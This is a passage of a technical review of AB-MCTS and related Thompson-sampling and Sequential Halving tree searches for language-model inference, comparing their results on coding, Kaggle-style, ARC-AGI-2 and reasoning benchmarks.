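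Inoue and colleagues give no regret bound. If a search always sends a fixed share of its calls to worse branches, its cumulative regret grows in proportion to the number of calls, even when the score distributions never change. Sellke and Valiant's factor of two doesn't apply to AB-MCTS-M, because their theorem requires independent arms and each score in AB-MCTS-M changes the predictions for all the other branches through μ_α.

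### Code Contest and MLE-Bench

Code Contest consists of problems from programming competitions. The search could use only the public tests, and an answer counted as correct only if it passed all the hidden ones. An early version of the paper compared AB-MCTS with repeated sampling and with a standard MCTS that used UCT and generated five children at a time.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o and 128 calls per problem, all three versions of AB-MCTS solved more problems than either baseline. AB-MCTS-M was ahead of both baselines at every budget, but the Beta version was slightly better at 128 calls. With the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 and up to 512 calls, the methods performed similarly on small budgets. AB-MCTS-M and the Beta version pulled ahead after 64 calls, and the Gaussian version did so later.

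The later version of the paper added sequential refinement as a baseline and two more benchmarks, and averaged its Code Contest results over three runs. AB-MCTS's advantage on Code Contest was smaller with DeepSeek-V3 than with GPT-4o. On LiveCodeBench, another set of competition problems, standard MCTS had the highest success rate. In the preprint's abstract, AB-MCTS "consistently outperforms" repeated sampling and standard MCTS, but the abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings omits "consistently".

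In MLE-Bench, the language model writes programs that train machine-learning models for past Kaggle competitions. Inoue and colleagues used three of the easier competitions and held back 20% of the training data to score answers during the search. Each candidate program could run for up to an hour on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, so the later version of the paper tested only AB-MCTS-M with GPT-4o and ran each search once.

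No baseline was best in all three competitions. Sequential refinement was the best baseline at predicting the properties of transparent conductors, where repeated sampling made no progress. Repeated sampling was much better than the other baselines at predicting which requests for free pizza would succeed. In the third competition, identifying who wrote horror stories, standard MCTS kept improving throughout the search. AB-MCTS-M did well in all three, so its main advantage may be that the user does not have to know in advance whether a task needs more answers or more refinement.

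The early version had used DeepSeek-V3 with 128 calls on the same competitions and compared two versions of AB-MCTS with repeated sampling:

| Competition | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent conductors | Error, lower is better | Both versions of AB-MCTS below 0.060, better than repeated sampling |
| Horror authors | Log loss, lower is better | Repeated sampling levelled off near 0.47, both versions of AB-MCTS did better |
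| Free pizza | Area under the ROC curve, higher is better | Gaussian AB-MCTS-A above 0.66, AB-MCTS-M slightly worse than repeated sampling |

### Thompson sampling or adaptive branching?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of Thompson sampling. Standard MCTS differs from AB-MCTS in both its selection rule and its fixed number of children. Repeated sampling and sequential refinement don't choose between branches at all. AB-MCTS-M and AB-MCTS-A differ in their value models and tree structures, but both use Thompson sampling.

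One useful test would keep the GEN branch and the posteriors but select by a high quantile instead of a random draw, as Greshler and colleagues did in their maze experiments. Another would use Thompson sampling with five children per node. A third would use a UCB search with progressive widening, which adds children gradually on a fixed schedule. If that search did as well as AB-MCTS, the flexible number of branches would explain most of the improvement.

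AB-MCTS built wider trees than standard MCTS with both language models, which suggests that branching matters. On LiveCodeBench with DeepSeek-V3, where standard MCTS won, sequential refinement also did better than repeated sampling, so depth was probably more valuable there.

### Several language models in one tree

AB-MCTS can also choose which language model to call. In one version, the program selects a node as before, then draws a score for each model based on all of that model's answers in the tree. In the other, every node has a separate GEN branch for each model, so the choice can depend on the position in the tree. A model that is poor at first attempts might still be good at correcting another model's mistakes.

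Inoue and colleagues tested the version with separate GEN branches on the 120 public evaluation problems of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. The models wrote the rule as a Python program, which was scored by how many examples it reproduced. Each search had 250 calls, and a problem counted as solved if any of the answers was correct.

Repeated sampling with OpenAI's o4-mini solved 23% of the problems, and AB-MCTS-A with the same model solved 27.5%, or about five more. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 raised the figure to just over 30%. DeepSeek-R1 was weaker on its own, but including it increased the number of problems solved. In one case, it corrected a wrong answer from o4-mini.

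Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes the combination as better than the individual models "by a large margin". That comparison counts a problem as solved if any of the 250 answers is correct. The official contest allows two final answers, and with a simple rule for choosing them, the combined search solved 19.2% of the problems. For many problems, the search found a correct answer that the rule did not choose.

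*MARTI-MARS²* (2026) uses this approach with a group of agents that learn to write code by reinforcement learning. Thompson sampling first picks an agent based on its results so far, and a second draw picks an action in that agent's part of the tree.

### Related searches with Thompson sampling

REx, a program-repair algorithm from 2024, used Thompson sampling before AB-MCTS did. *Progressive Content Refinement with Decaying Reward Joint LinUCB* (2026) describes REx as a bandit that gains a new arm with every program. REx chooses directly among all the programs written so far, without having to descend the tree. A program that passes more tests starts with a more favourable Beta distribution.

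*TGPR* (2025) uses a similar tree only during training. It uses Thompson sampling with Beta distributions to choose which faulty program to refine, and trains a model on the resulting attempts. The trained model answers in a single try, so only the developer has to run the search.

In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the nodes are coding agents that create children by editing their own code. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), the system chooses which agent to test by Thompson sampling on each agent's own record of solved and failed tasks. To choose which agent to modify, it applies Thompson sampling to the combined record of each agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this combined record as a Beta distribution over the success rate of a "clade".

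The two records can favour different agents. Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 tasks, but its clade has solved only 20 of 60. Agent B has solved 5 of 10, and its clade 36 of 60. A is slightly better at the tasks, but B's modifications have worked much better, so the search would usually modify B. The search samples success rates rather than individual results, so the draws vary less with more data, as in ordinary Thompson sampling. A clade's success rate can still change as new descendants join it.

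*Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) points out that REx and AB-MCTS use only scores and search statistics. They therefore cannot distinguish between two programs that each pass half the tests, even if one needs a single corrected line and the other a new algorithm. The paper's method, CodeTriage, uses the text of the program and the proposed edit to learn which repairs are worth trying.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) gives a regret bound for a related setting, in which a language model repeatedly revises a program and its tests. The paper treats the language model as a Thompson sampler. The model takes the place of the posterior because its training data include many failed attempts followed by a correct solution. The bound assumes that the model samples each solution with roughly the probability that the solution is the best one. The paper has only indirect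 evidence for this assumption. The analysis also treats the task as a bandit problem, so the bound does not cover the choice between branches in AB-MCTS.

### The case for Sequential Halving

Thompson sampling does not account for how many calls remain. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) adapts the search to a fixed budget of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Sequential Halving is also designed for a known budget. It suits searches where only the final choice matters, which is the case Tolpin and Shimony raised in their objection to UCB.

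Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, tested this idea on step-by-step reasoning. In their ReSCALE search, each branch is one line of reasoning rather than a complete answer, and a trained network estimates the value of each partial solution. At the root, ReSCALE adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the language model's log-probabilities for the candidate lines. It keeps the lines with the highest totals, which amounts to sampling several different lines according to those probabilities. Sequential Halving then divides the search among them.

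The baseline was an AlphaZero-style search. Both used Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, fine-tuned for each task. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and in Game24 the solver has to combine four numbers to make 24. The table gives average accuracy over several search settings at each budget:

| Token budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, AlphaZero | Game24, ReSCALE |
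|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

The AlphaZero-style search became less accurate with the large budget. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that it concentrated on a few lines of reasoning and then chose the most visited one, even when a better alternative had received few visits.

They also tested the two changes separately, which Inoue and colleagues had not done for AB-MCTS. ReSCALE solved 60.1% of GSM8K problems with 50 simulations. Replacing Sequential Halving with AlphaZero's selection rule at the root lowered the solve rate by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

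The advantage is smaller when each method uses its best settings. On GSM8K, the best result was 60.2% for ReSCALE and 58.8% for the AlphaZero-style search. On Game24, the AlphaZero-style search had the best result of all, 86.7% with a small budget, compared with 85.9% for ReSCALE. Sequential Halving therefore mainly prevented large budgets from making results worse.

Ugadiarov and colleagues did not compare ReSCALE with Thompson sampling. Sequential Halving also needs a fixed list of candidates at the start, whereas AB-MCTS decides during the search how many answers to generate. A version of AB-MCTS with Sequential Halving would therefore need another way to decide when to stop generating new answers.
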